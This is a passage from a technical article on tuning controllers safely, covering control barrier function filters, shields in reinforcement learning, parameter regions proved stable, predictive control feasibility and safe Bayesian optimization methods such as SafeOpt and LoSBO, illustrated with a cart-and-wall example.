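| Predictive filter | Find a small final set | Optimize a plan of N steps | Safety as long as a first plan exists | Heavy computation at every step |
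| Shield | Solve a game on a finite model | Look up the permitted actions | No violation in any environment the model covers | A finite model that covers the real system |

Barrier programs need little online computation for the continuous-time plants described so far, where the condition is linear in u. For discrete-time nonlinear systems, the condition usually isn't convex, as He and colleagues point out, and using a neural network as the barrier function makes the search for u even harder. They avoid this by making Q a convex quadratic function of u.

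A barrier program also minimizes only the current change to the input, not changes that may become necessary later. On the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues compared their filters with an ideal one that was given all future commands. The commands alternated between full torque in each direction for six seconds. The ideal filter overrode them for about the first 1.8 s and then passed every remaining command. Its total change to the commands was far smaller than that of any practical filter.

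### Safe but stuck

A valid filter keeps the cart from hitting the wall, but it doesn't make the cart park. Suppose a tuner tries k_d = −0.2, so that the second term of the controller adds energy to the motion instead of damping it. Without a filter, the cart would swing more and more widely around its target until it hit the wall. With γ = 1.5, the filter removes energy each time the cart approaches the wall, and the cart ends up swinging forever between about 12 cm and 1.02 m from the wall, a repeating motion called a limit cycle.

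The nominal controller is plainly at fault there. But a filter can also spoil a good one. Consider a robot in the plane whose velocity the controller sets directly. Its target is the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1 m has its centre at (3, 0). The nominal controller is

u = (−k₁·x, −k₂·y)

which reaches the target from everywhere if there is no obstacle and both gains are positive. At the point (4, 0), on the far edge of the obstacle, it drives the robot straight into the obstacle. The nearest safe velocity is zero, so the robot stops and stays there.

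With k₁ = k₂ = 1 this hardly matters, because a robot slightly off the axis slides around the obstacle and goes on to the target. Near the stopping point, it drifts along the edge away from the axis at a rate proportional to 4k₁ − k₂. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 5 this rate is negative, so the filter traps the robot. Any robot on the edge within 41 degrees of the axis, measured from the obstacle's centre, slides back to (4, 0) and stays there.

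*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition for these unwanted equilibria, which are states other than the target where the filtered system comes to rest. They occur only on the edge of the safe set, at points where the nominal motion is exactly opposite to the push the filter can add. Their location doesn't depend on the barrier gain γ, so tuning γ can't remove them.

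For plants with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues also count these equilibria. If the unsafe region is bounded, as the round obstacle is, there are 2l − 1 of them for some integer l ≥ 1, and l of them are saddles. Almost no motion converges to a saddle. The example fits this count. With equal gains there is one equilibrium, a saddle. With k₂ = 5 there are three, the trap at (4, 0) and a saddle on either side of it, at 41 degrees.

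At least one unwanted equilibrium is therefore unavoidable around such an obstacle. A designer can only try to make it a saddle, which is not always possible. In one example with a non-convex obstacle, Mestres and colleagues found traps for every nominal controller that would be stable without the filter.

They also show that filters can produce limit cycles or trajectories that go to infinity, even when the nominal controller alone would bring the system to the target from every starting state. In planar systems, suitable filter parameters prevent the limit cycles.

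### Tuning the gain and the filter together

Changing the filter's cost function can also free the robot from the trap. The program above weights changes to every component of the input equally. If it instead gives sideways changes two thirds of the weight of forward ones, the drift at (4, 0) becomes proportional to 6k₁ − k₂. This is positive for k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 5, so the robot escapes with the same gains as before.

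Chen and colleagues use an algorithm to find such combinations. It tunes the nominal gain matrix, the barrier gain and the weights in the filter's cost together. For each setting, it simulates the filtered system from 512 random starts and scores the final squared distance from the target plus a tenth of the squared distance accumulated along the way. A trapped robot scores badly on both terms, so following the gradient of this score moves the search away from settings with traps.

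An additional constraint keeps the nominal controller stable at every update. Chen and colleagues state this requirement as a Lyapunov condition and rewrite it as inequalities between determinants, which a gradient method can handle. They prove that if the first setting satisfies these inequalities, every later one does too, so the engineer can stop training at any time.

The method was tested on a robot with directly commanded velocity in three settings. In the first, the robot had to stay inside a disk. The initial controller had two unwanted equilibria, one of them a trap, and none were observed after training. In the second, with a single round obstacle, training turned a trap into an unstable equilibrium, which is the best possible result there. In the third, with five elliptical obstacles in a box, the initial controller had three traps and one unstable equilibrium. After training,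 only unstable equilibria remained, and the robot reached the target from every sampled start.

These simulations ran from sampled starts, so they could have missed a small trap. The robot also has no inertia and the experiments set no input limits, so every positive barrier gain is valid and the algorithm can change it freely. On the cart this would be dangerous, because a search for quick convergence could raise γ above the largest value the motor supports. The argument that any tuning is safe covers the nominal gains and the cost weights, but not the barrier gain.

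### Training with a filter and running without it

A controller tuned with a safety filter on can be unsafe without it. Suppose the tuner scores the cart by how soon it first comes within 10 cm of its target, starting from rest at 2 m. With the filter on, the cart takes 1.9 s at k_d = 0.4 and 4.4 s at k_d = 2, so the tuner selects the weaker damping. No collisions occur during tuning because the filter brakes the cart. If the filter is later removed to save computation, the cart runs into the wall.

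Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to score an unsafe action that a shield replaces during training. The first gives the original action the reward earned by its replacement. Training then doesn't discourage unsafe actions, and the final policy may choose many of them. The second gives the original action a penalty, which discourages unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them all. In both cases the shield must stay on after training.

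Penalizing the learner for the shield's corrections can also lead to a worse result. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the learner found the best route only when it received no penalty and submitted a ranking of three actions, from which the shield took the first safe one. It settled on a worse route when it was penalized or could submit only one action at a time.

Otherwise, training with a shield had little downside in these experiments. A simulated car with a shield learned faster than one without and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. On an Atari submarine game, the shield made no difference to the score. In theory, the environment and the shield together form an ordinary decision problem, so learning algorithms that converge on such problems still converge, provided the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions stays the same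 throughout training.

The reverse order, training without a filter and adding one later, is the safer mistake because a valid filter protects the system whatever the controller has learned. But the gains were tuned for motions that the filter now changes, and the system may get stuck in a trap that didn't exist during training, like the one at (4, 0).

### A filter among moving obstacles

Kim's test among 20 moving obstacles, mentioned earlier, followed this reverse order. Two policies learned to steer the robot to a goal. One was trained with an ordinary reward, and the other with an added penalty whenever it violated the barrier condition. Kim then ran each policy with and without a filter that had not been used in training.

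Over 500 episodes per setting, the filter alone cut the base policy's collision rate from 19.4 to 10.8 percent, and the barrier-based reward alone cut it to 15.6 percent. The two together cut it to 9.8 percent and raised the success rate from 80.6 to 90.2 percent. In each setting, the success and collision rates add up to 100 percent, which suggests that the filter didn't leave robots stuck short of their goals.

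If the episodes are independent, the difference between two of these rates has a standard error of about two percentage points. The filter's effect on the base policy is far larger than that. The effect of the reward alone is less certain, and the final change from 10.8 to 9.8 percent could easily be due to chance.

A valid filter would have given zero, so this one wasn't valid. One cause Kim names is conflict between the barrier conditions of different obstacles, which a simple example reproduces. Suppose a robot in a corridor has an obstacle on each side at distance d, both approaching at speed w. The obstacle on the left requires u ≥ w − γd, and the one on the right requires u ≤ γd − w. If d is less than w/γ, no velocity satisfies both conditions, although each can be satisfied alone. With γ = 2 per second and obstacles moving at 1 m/s, this happens below half a metre. In the plane the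 robot can try to dodge sideways, but other obstacles may block it. Sampling adds to the problem, because Kim's controller updated its command only every 0.1 s and the obstacles kept moving in between.

The crowd study shows how much collision risk can remain when a filter uses barrier functions that nobody has proved valid together, so it doesn't contradict the argument that a valid filter makes every tuning safe. More training of the policy is unlikely to remove that risk. A guarantee would need a known bound on the obstacles' speed and a combined safe set in which the robot always has a velocity that satisfies every condition.

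## Restricting tuning to parameters already proved safe

An engineer can prove in advance that every parameter value in some region is acceptable and restrict the tuner to that region, instead of using a safety filter to check every command. The tuner can then use any search method, because the proof covers every value it can pick. This also prevents some faults that a filter does not. With k_d = −0.2, the filtered cart never hit the wall but oscillated forever, and requiring k_d to be positive excludes that setting before anyone tries it.

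### A region of stable gains

So far the cart's motor has delivered the commanded acceleration instantly, but a real motor takes time to build up force. Suppose the actual acceleration a follows the command u with a lag τ:

τ · da/dt = u − a

Under the nominal controller, the cart's motion is then a combination of terms e^(st), where s solves

τs³ + s² + k_d·s + k_p = 0

The cart is stable if every solution s has a negative real part. The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a classical test on the coefficients, shows that for positive τ this happens exactly when

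k_p > 0 and k_d > τ·k_p

Without lag, any two positive gains are stable, including k_p = 30 and k_d = 2. With a lag of 0.1 s, k_p = 30 needs a k_d above 3, so the same gains are unstable, and a small swing around the target grows by about 55 percent in each cycle of 1.2 s. The motor's limit of 5 m/s² slows the growth, but the swing still widens until the cart hits the wall, because saturation weakens both gains by roughly the same factor and leaves k_d too small relative to k_p.

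A region computed from the lag-free model therefore includes gains that destabilize the real cart. If the engineer knows only an upper bound on the lag, the region should be computed from that bound, since the condition becomes stricter as τ grows. A box with k_p from 1 to 15 and k_d from 2 to 6 is a convenient choice. Its worst corner, k_p = 15 and k_d = 2, is stable for any lag below 0.13 s, so the whole box is too.

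A stable controller can still drive the cart into the wall. Suppose the cart starts at rest no more than 2 m from the wall, and so no more than 1.5 m from its target. If the motor has no lag, the cart won't overshoot when k_d ≥ 2√k_p and k_p is at most 3.3. The bound on k_p keeps the largest command, 1.5·k_p, within the motor's limit of 5 m/s². A safety filter still needs a correct model, because the barrier conditions derived earlier also assume that the motor responds instantly.

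### Keeping a tuner inside the region

Suppose the tuner proposes k_p = 30 and k_d = 2. Clipping moves each out-of-range parameter to the nearest end of its range, which gives k_p = 15 and k_d = 2. Projection moves the whole proposal to the nearest point of the safe region. For the region k_d ≥ 0.1·k_p + 0.5, which includes a small margin, that point is about k_p = 29.9 and k_d = 3.5. Both results are stable at a lag of 0.1 s, but clipping halves the position gain while projection keeps nearly all of it.

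Projection is easy here because the region has straight edges. For neural networks, *Youla-REN* (2021) points out that the set of stabilizing parameters is often highly non-convex, so projecting onto it takes a lot of computation.

The tuner can also work with an unrestricted number q and convert it into a parameter that is always in range. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) uses

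θ = ½(θ_max − θ_min)·tanh(q) + ½(θ_max + θ_min)

The formula is smooth, so gradient methods can work through it, but they slow down near the ends of the range. At q = 3, the slope is only 1 percent of its value at q = 0. The paper applies the formula to cost weights and takes the ranges from domain knowledge. This keeps the weights positive and training numerically stable, but it isn't a proof that the controlled machine is safe.

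Chen and colleagues, whose method for tuning gains and filter together keeps the nominal controller stable, avoid projection by limiting each update. Write the stability requirement as C(θ) ≤ 0 and the update as Δ. If the curvature of C is at most L, then

C(θ + Δ) ≤ C(θ) + ∇C(θ)·Δ + ½L‖Δ‖²

The algorithm picks only updates that satisfy

r·C(θ) + ∇C(θ)·Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2δ) ≤ 0

with r between 0 and 1 and δ below 1/L. Combining the two inequalities gives C(θ + Δ) ≤ (1 − r)·C(θ), so an update can use up at most a fraction r of the remaining margin. Errors in the estimated gradient of the cost don't affect this argument, but errors in the plant model do. With a lag-free model of the cart, the algorithm would accept k_p = 30 and k_d = 2.

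### Parametrizations without unstable values

For linear plants, the tuner can use the Youla parametrization of 1976 to search a set that includes every stabilizing linear controller and contains only stabilizing controllers. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) describes this parametrization as a complete solution for such plants.

One version starts from any stabilizing controller, such as k_p = 1 and k_d = 2 on the lag-free cart. A computer runs a model of the controlled cart alongside the real one and feeds the difference between measured and predicted motion into a filter Q, which must be stable. The computer then adds Q's output to the commands of both the real cart and the model. If the model is exact, both respond identically to Q, so the difference contains only the effects of outside disturbances and any initial mismatch. Q's output therefore never feeds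 back into its input, and no stable Q can make the cart unstable.

*Youla-REN* extends this to nonlinear policies built from a special type of neural network. Every policy in its search space makes the controlled system contracting, meaning any two of the system's trajectories converge exponentially to each other.

The argument for Q fails if the model omits a motor lag, because the difference then depends on the command, and Q starts reacting to its own output. The plain linear version also doesn't account for the motor's limit or the wall.

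### Learning the cost of a predictive controller

Model predictive control (MPC) handles such limits explicitly. It plans ahead like the predictive filter, but it serves as the main controller and picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. For the cart, the cost could be the sum of q·(p − 0.5)² + r·u² over N steps, with weights q and r. The plan must also respect all limits and end in a safe final set, called the terminal set in MPC.

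The key property is recursive feasibility, meaning that if the controller has a valid plan now, it will also have one at the next step. As in the proof for the predictive filter, the old plan is still valid after it is shifted forward by one step and extended by one input. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that this proof needs fixed constraints as well as an exact model. The proof doesn't involve the cost, so a tuner can change q and r at every step without losing feasibility, as long as they stay positive.

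Stability is less robust to learned weights. The usual proof requires that, at each step inside the terminal set, the terminal cost falls by at least the step cost. Take the plant x_next = x + u with step cost q·x² + u², terminal cost 2x² and terminal controller u = −x/2. The terminal cost falls by 1.5x² per step and the step cost is (q + 0.25)·x², so the proof holds only for q up to 1.25. *Stability-informed Bayesian Optimization for MPC Cost Function Learning* (2024) learns the step cost, leaves the terminal cost unchanged, and adds stability information to the search. According to the paper, the controller can't guarantee the state constraints when the model doesn't match the plant.

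Learning other parts of the controller can break the feasibility proof itself.

| What learning changes | Effect on the shifted plan |
|---|---|
| Cost weights | None |
| Planning horizon | A shorter plan may not reach the terminal set |
| Safety distance or assumed disturbances | A larger margin may forbid the old plan |
| Terminal set or its controller | The plan may end outside the new set, or the new controller may not stay in it |
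| Plant model | The next state may differ from the prediction |

Suppose the cart is moving at 3 m/s with a horizon of 20 steps of 0.05 s, and a tuner halves the horizon to save computation. Ten steps of full braking remove only 2.5 m/s, so no plan can bring the cart to rest within the shorter horizon. *Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Meta-Parameters Through Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tunes the horizon among other parameters, and states that its method has no explicit mechanism for recursive feasibility.

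More caution can also cause the failure. A cart 0.5 m from the wall and approaching at 2 m/s can stop 10 cm short of it at best. If a tuner raises the required safety distance from 5 to 20 cm, no valid plan is left. *SRL-MPC* (2026) trains a policy that adjusts the safety distance a robot keeps from others, along with two cost weights.

A learned terminal set is acceptable if it is itself proved safe. *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (2025) proves feasibility if its learned terminal controller keeps the system inside the learned set.

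Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, let learning change nearly everything, including the assumed set of disturbances. They note that their feasibility proof is "valid in case θ is kept fixed", where θ is the parameters, and suggest three ways to handle updates: apply an update only if the new problem has a solution, shrink the update until it does, or make feasibility a constraint in the learning problem. Each lets the proof apply again with the new parameters. They had no feasibility problems in their simulations but left a closer study to future work.

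A common way to avoid these checks is to add a slack variable, which lets the plan violate limits at a penalty, as is also done for predictive filters. *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) uses slack to ensure feasibility for every parameter value, but loses the hard guarantee. Zanon and Gros also add slack to handle disturbances outside the assumed set, and acknowledge that safety may be lost when one occurs. They argue that no finite amount of data can rule out such a disturbance without further assumptions.

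### Replacing the solver with a neural network

Differentiable predictive control trains a neural network to replace MPC. Training simulates the system with a known model and adjusts the network by following the gradient of the cost through the simulation. During operation the network computes the control input directly. No solver enforces the limits, so the safety proof has to cover the trained network.

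Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, propose such a proof. At each state of the training runs, they compute the margin in a discrete barrier condition,

m(x) = h(x_next) − (1 − η)·h(x)

with η between 0 and 1. If m is positive at a training state and changes by at most L per unit of distance, it can't become negative within a distance m/L of that state. Each training state is thus the center of a ball in which the network satisfies the condition. If the balls cover every safe state that the system can reach at each step, the network keeps h non-negative from every safe start.

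This requires an exact model without random disturbances, and the plant, the network and h must all be Lipschitz continuous. A safe trajectory must exist from every safe start, and every training run must satisfy the barrier condition without slack. The paper shows that a finite number of balls suffices but doesn't construct the samples. Wu and Drgoňa also state that the chance of a violation never rises as training samples are added. Their proof adds new balls to the old ones, but retraining changes the network, which may shrink the old balls.

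A network trained on 50 starting states stabilized an unstable linear plant with two state variables in 96.4 percent of 1,000 runs from random starting states, and the remaining runs diverged severely. With 100 training states, none of the test runs violated the limits. On a linearized drone model with twelve state variables, 16 training states were enough to avoid violations in all 2,000 test runs.

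These results are encouraging, but they come from tests, and the paper doesn't report checking that the balls cover the region. Full coverage would be hard to achieve for the drone. If the safe region were a cube in suitable units, 16 balls could cover it only if each had a radius of more than three quarters of the cube's side. *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) uses similar balls around stored solutions, and notes that one of its conditions may be overly conservative because that condition uses the smallest radius in the data set.

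### Switching between stable gains

A proof that each setting in a region is safe assumes that the setting stays fixed. Suppose that, with k_d = 0.4 and no motor lag, a learned schedule sets k_p = 1 while the cart moves away from its target and k_p = 9 while it returns. If k_p is held at either value, any swing dies out. Switching between them makes the swing double about every 1.9 s, and a cart released 5 cm from its target hits the wall within ten seconds.

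This happens because switching k_p adds more energy, E = ½v² + ½k_p·(p − 0.5)², than damping removes. Raising k_p from 1 to 9 at the far end of a swing multiplies the stored energy by nine. Lowering it back to 1 at the target removes no energy, because p − 0.5 is zero there. Fixed ranges for the gains, like those for the fish-like robot, don't prevent this switching.

One remedy is a common Lyapunov function, a single function that decreases under every permitted gain. E works if only k_d changes, since it doesn't contain k_d. For a changing k_p, let e = p − 0.5 and k_d = 3, and take

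V = ½v² + 1.5·e·v + 3.5·e²

which changes at the rate

dV/dt = −1.5v² − (k_p − 2.5)·e·v − 1.5·k_p·e²

This is negative everywhere except at the target for every k_p from 0.5 to 13.5, however fast k_p changes. For quadratic functions like V, the permitted range must satisfy √k_max − √k_min < k_d. With k_d = 0.4, a range that starts at 1 must end below 1.96.

The other standard remedy is to limit how fast the parameters change. For the cart with k_d = 0.4, waiting at least 3.5 s after each switch is enough, because two switches, up and back down, can multiply E by at most nine, and the damping over the two waits reduces it by a larger factor. For predictive controllers tuned by reinforcement learning, *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) mentions trust regions, which restrict the size of each update. A size limit helps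 only if updates are also infrequent enough, because many small changes in quick succession can add up to a large, fast change.

A compromise is to give each setting its own Lyapunov function and test every change. Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes*, require successive terminal costs and gains to be compatible, so that the overall Lyapunov function never increases. This is less restrictive than requiring a single gain that stabilizes every possible model, because such a gain may not exist. In *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026), the controller rejects any change that fails the test and keeps its old model estimate and gain. Switching between barrier gains raises further difficulties because it also changes the certified set.

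### The cost in performance

The box for the cart excludes many good settings. For example, k_p = 30 and k_d = 6 is outside the box but stable at a lag of 0.1 s. On the slope that adds 0.5 m/s² towards the wall, the cart settles 1.7 cm from its target with k_p = 30 and 3.3 cm away with k_p = 15. If the true lag is 0.02 s, even k_p = 30 and k_d = 2 is stable, so excluding it has no benefit. Measuring the lag more accurately would improve performance more than searching the box more effectively.

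The extra damping that protects against fast switching also slows the cart's response. With k_p = 1, raising k_d from 2 to 3 makes the slowest part of the response about 2.6 times slower. A tuner that changes gains only between runs doesn't need this protection and can keep the lower k_d.

In predictive control, learning only the cost weights preserves feasibility without extra work, but it can't correct overly cautious constraints. Zanon and Gros therefore let learning reshape the disturbance set to suit the task, provided the set still contains every disturbance observed so far. In their partly optimized Matlab code, recomputing the constraints after an update took about twice as long as solving the control problem. If the model is too poor to give a useful safe region, the tuner has to estimate one from data, as *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian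 Processes* (2022) does for the parameters of a predictive controller.

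## Searching for better gains on the real machine without unsafe trials

Proving that a whole region of gains is safe requires a model of the machine. Without a good model, an engineer can search on the machine itself, starting from gains that already work and moving away from them only as far as the measurements justify. Safe Bayesian optimization algorithms do this, with a proof that all trials are safe with high probability under certain conditions, but the programs people run have often not met those conditions.

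### Two unknown functions

Each setting θ of the parameters leads to a run, and the engineer can compute two numbers from the recorded motion: the performance f(θ) and a safety margin g(θ). Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, give the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run as an example of g. The task is to

maximize f(θ), with g(θ) ≥ 0 in every trial

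The constraint applies to every setting the search tries, not just the one it finally recommends. The engineer can't rule out unsafe settings in advance, because g is unknown and each measurement of it is noisy and requires a run on the machine.

Take the cart without motor lag, with k_p = 1 and every run starting from rest 2 m from the wall. The only parameter is the damping gain k_d, which may lie between 0 and 1.4. The true margin in metres is

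g(k_d) = 0.5 − 1.5·exp(−π·k_d/√(4 − k_d²))

but the tuner doesn't have this formula. At k_d = 1.4 the cart stays 43 cm from the wall. Below the limit of about 0.66 found earlier it hits the wall, and a search for speed heads that way.

### Confidence bands from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. It treats the function's values at different settings as correlated random variables, so a measurement at one setting also carries information about neighboring settings. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance of two values whose settings are a distance d apart. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the Matérn kernel

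k(d) = κ²·(1 + √3·d/ℓ)·exp(−√3·d/ℓ)

where κ is the typical size of the function's values. The length-scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. After a single measurement y with noise variance σ², the prediction at distance d has

mean μ = k(d)·y / (κ² + σ²)
variance s² = κ² − k(d)² / (κ² + σ²)

With more measurements, matrices replace the single numbers. The confidence band runs from μ − βs to μ + βs, and the factor β sets its width.

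Suppose the engineer chooses κ = 0.5 m, ℓ = 0.5, σ = 2 cm and β = 2, and a first run at k_d = 1.4 gives a margin of 0.43 m. The band is then 0.43 ± 0.04 m at 1.4, but it widens to 0.41 ± 0.31 m at 1.3 and 0.36 ± 0.53 m at 1.2, where the margin remains very uncertain.

These numbers depend on the engineer's choices as much as on the measurement. Berkenkamp and colleagues fix κ and ℓ before the first trial instead of fitting them to incoming data, because a band with fitted values may miss the true function.

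### SafeOpt, one trial at a time

Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced the best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015. It needs at least one setting that the engineer knows to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L, which is a bound on how much g changes per unit change in the parameter. For the cart, the steepest slope is 2.36 m per unit, at k_d = 0, so L = 2.5 is valid.

After each trial, SafeOpt updates the band and takes its lower end l(θ) as the worst plausible margin. It then adds to the safe set every setting θ′ for which some setting θ already in the set satisfies

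l(θ) − L·|θ − θ′| ≥ 0

For the cart, the lower end at a gain of 1.4 is 0.39 m. The margin can shrink by at most 2.5 m per unit of gain, so it can't reach zero within 0.39/2.5 = 0.156 of 1.4. The safe set therefore grows from the single value 1.4 to the range from 1.24 to 1.4.

SafeOpt then considers two kinds of settings in the safe set for its next trial. Expanders are settings where a good result would enlarge the set. For example, at 1.24 the upper end of the band is about 0.83 m, so a trial there could certify settings down to 0.91. Maximizers are settings that could still be the best, because the upper end of their performance band is at least as high as the highest lower end of any setting in the safe set. SafeOpt tries the expander or maximizer with the widest band.

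A trial at k_d = 1.24 gives a margin of about 0.38 m and extends the safe set down to 1.11. If every trial is at the lower edge of the set and the noise is zero, six trials extend it to 0.80. The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks, and the growth stops near 0.70, where the true margin is no larger than the 4 cm of uncertainty. The search therefore never adds the settings between 0.66 and 0.70, although they are safe.

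It also can't jump. If a second range of good gains lay beyond a range of unsafe ones, SafeOpt would never reach it.

### What the theorem promises

Berkenkamp and colleagues extend SafeOpt to several safety constraints at once. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial satisfies every constraint. They also prove that, with the same probability, the recommended setting after a finite number of trials is within a chosen tolerance of the best one that a safe search could have reached from the same start.

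The proof assumes a finite list of candidate settings, a safe starting set, a correct Lipschitz constant, and noise whose large values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The remaining assumption concerns the shape of f and g. Each must be a sum of bumps with the shape of the kernel, and its norm must be at most a known number B. (The full name is the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS.) For a function with weights α_i on bumps centred at θ_i,

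norm² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i·α_j·k(θ_i, θ_j)

Steep changes make the norm large. With κ = 1, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. If the values at two settings have a correlation of 0.99, a function that rises from −1 to 1 between those settings has a norm of at least 14.

The band must then have the width

β = B + 4σ·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where γ is the largest amount of information that the measurements so far could have carried. The probability in the theorem comes only from the measurement noise. The function itself can be anything with norm at most B, even one that an adversary picked.

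### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) reported the first test on a real robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two gains of the position controller of a small commercial drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In each trial the drone had to move 1 m sideways, and the computer scored the first five seconds. The drone also had a proprietary onboard controller that nobody outside the manufacturer could model.

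A trial counted as safe if its cost was no more than 95 percent of the initial estimate of the starting controller's cost. The search space had 10,000 combinations of gains and deliberately included some that were certain to crash the drone. The starting gains were stable but sluggish. Over 30 trials, the algorithm found a fast, smooth controller without trying any setting that violated the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with unstable gains, because the confidence band was widest there.

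The version used on the drone, however, dropped the theorem's Lipschitz constant and treated a setting as safe if the lower end of the band was above the threshold. For the cart, this would certify settings down to 1.27 after the first trial, close to the 1.24 of the Lipschitz rule. Lemma 2 in the 2016 paper shows that the safety guarantee still holds after this change, although the proof that the method finds the best reachable setting no longer applies.

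The more important change is that the drone's band had a constant width of β = 2 instead of the width used in the proof. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that the proved width may be too conservative for experiments, and that a constant width roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole search. Under a normal distribution, a value falls below μ − 2s about 2.3 percent of the time. If every trial were right at the edge of the safe set and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe trial in 30 would be 50 percent. The drone's trials weren't all at the edge, which may be why the experiment went well.

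### When the band is too narrow

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined the consequences of this shortcut. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the proved width with a heuristic, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4, so the theorem no longer applies. An engineer can't find a good constant by trial and error, because the errors would be the accidents the method is meant to prevent.

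They first tested the band by itself. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 and, for each one, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. With β = 2, the true function left the band somewhere in an average of 2,727 of each function's 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. A spread this wide means the failures were concentrated in some functions, for which most data sets failed. The measurements came from the interval between 0 and 1, while the check covered −2 to 2, so some of the failures may have been far from any data, where SafeOpt would not have sampled.

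A test of SafeOpt itself used a correct Lipschitz constant and β = 2. On the worst of 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial. The average across the functions was much lower. Another test ran SafeOpt with the proved width for three values of the norm bound B, when the true norm was 10.

| Width of the band | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
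|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Proved, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Proved, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Proved, B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

Final performance is the share of the distance from the safety threshold to the best value that the search covered. An engineer can't rely on the average of 3.95 percent, because they have one machine with one unknown function and can't know whether it resembles the worst of the hundred. The table also shows why people use constants, since almost a third of the runs never got started even with a correct B.

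A wrong kernel is dangerous too. With a length-scale four times too long, SafeOpt made unsafe trials even though it used the proved width.

### The norm that nobody knows

With the right B, then, SafeOpt is safe in practice as well as in theory. But Fiedler and colleagues went through the known formulas for the norm and found none that engineers could use to calculate B from what they realistically know. One formula, for example, writes the norm as a weighted sum over a function's frequencies, with higher frequencies weighted more heavily, but an engineer who has never seen the function doesn't know its frequencies. Choosing a very large B to be safe doesn't work either, because the search gets stuck and nobody can tell what counts as large.

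Measurements alone give only a lower bound on the true function's norm, namely the norm of the smoothest function through the data. The true norm could be far larger if the function wiggles between the measured settings. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that the heuristics used in place of a real bound "invalidate all safety guarantees".

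Controller tuning makes the problem worse, because performance often collapses where the system becomes unstable. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a plant whose state is multiplied by a at each step. With a = 0.9999 the state slowly decays to zero, and with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. A tiny change in the parameter can therefore change the score enormously and give the function a huge norm, even if the function is smooth at every setting a careful search would try.

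### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the norm out of the safety argument altogether. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization or LoSBO, requires a Lipschitz constant L and a hard limit E on the measurement error. A measurement y at θ certifies every setting θ′ with

y − E − L·|θ − θ′| ≥ 0

The proof is that the true margin at θ is at least y − E and can drop by at most L·|θ − θ′| between θ and θ′, so g(θ′) is not negative. For the cart, with an error of at most 2 cm, the first run again certifies settings down to 1.24.

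This guarantee holds with certainty as long as L and E are correct. The Gaussian process is now used only to choose which safe setting to try next. The engineer can therefore choose β, the kernel and the length-scale freely, and change them during the search, because a bad choice slows the search but doesn't make it unsafe. In the tests on 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe trials, failed to start in 0.018 percent of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9 percent, higher than that of any version of SafeOpt in the table.

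These results make the method look a little better than it would on a real machine, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true functions, which are unknown in practice, and added 10 percent. For the cart, runs at k_d = 1.4 and 1.3 suggest a slope of about 0.33 m per unit. With L = 0.33, the rule would certify every k_d down to 0.16, where the cart would end up 67 cm behind the wall. The slope is gentle near the starting point and steep where the settings are dangerous, so a safe search samples only the gentle part. Fiedler and colleagues rule out estimating L from trials because those trials would already have to be safe.

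*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge each case. Tokmak and colleagues object that L and E are usually unknown as well, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Stenger and colleagues also call finding L "not trivial", but mention a study that used the Lipschitz approach to tune a car's steering controller.

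I think the advantage of L is that an engineer who knows the machine can check or dispute it. For example, they could assess whether halving the damping could reduce the clearance by more than a metre. There is no comparable way to discuss B.

LoSBO has smaller drawbacks too. There is no proof that it finds the best reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it sometimes won't, though they never saw this happen. A safe setting near the threshold can also give a reading below it, which looks like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E avoids these false alarms but makes the search more cautious. Like SafeOpt, LoSBO works on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by running an ordinary local optimizer inside the ball of settings certified safe around each measured one.

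### Estimating the norm from data

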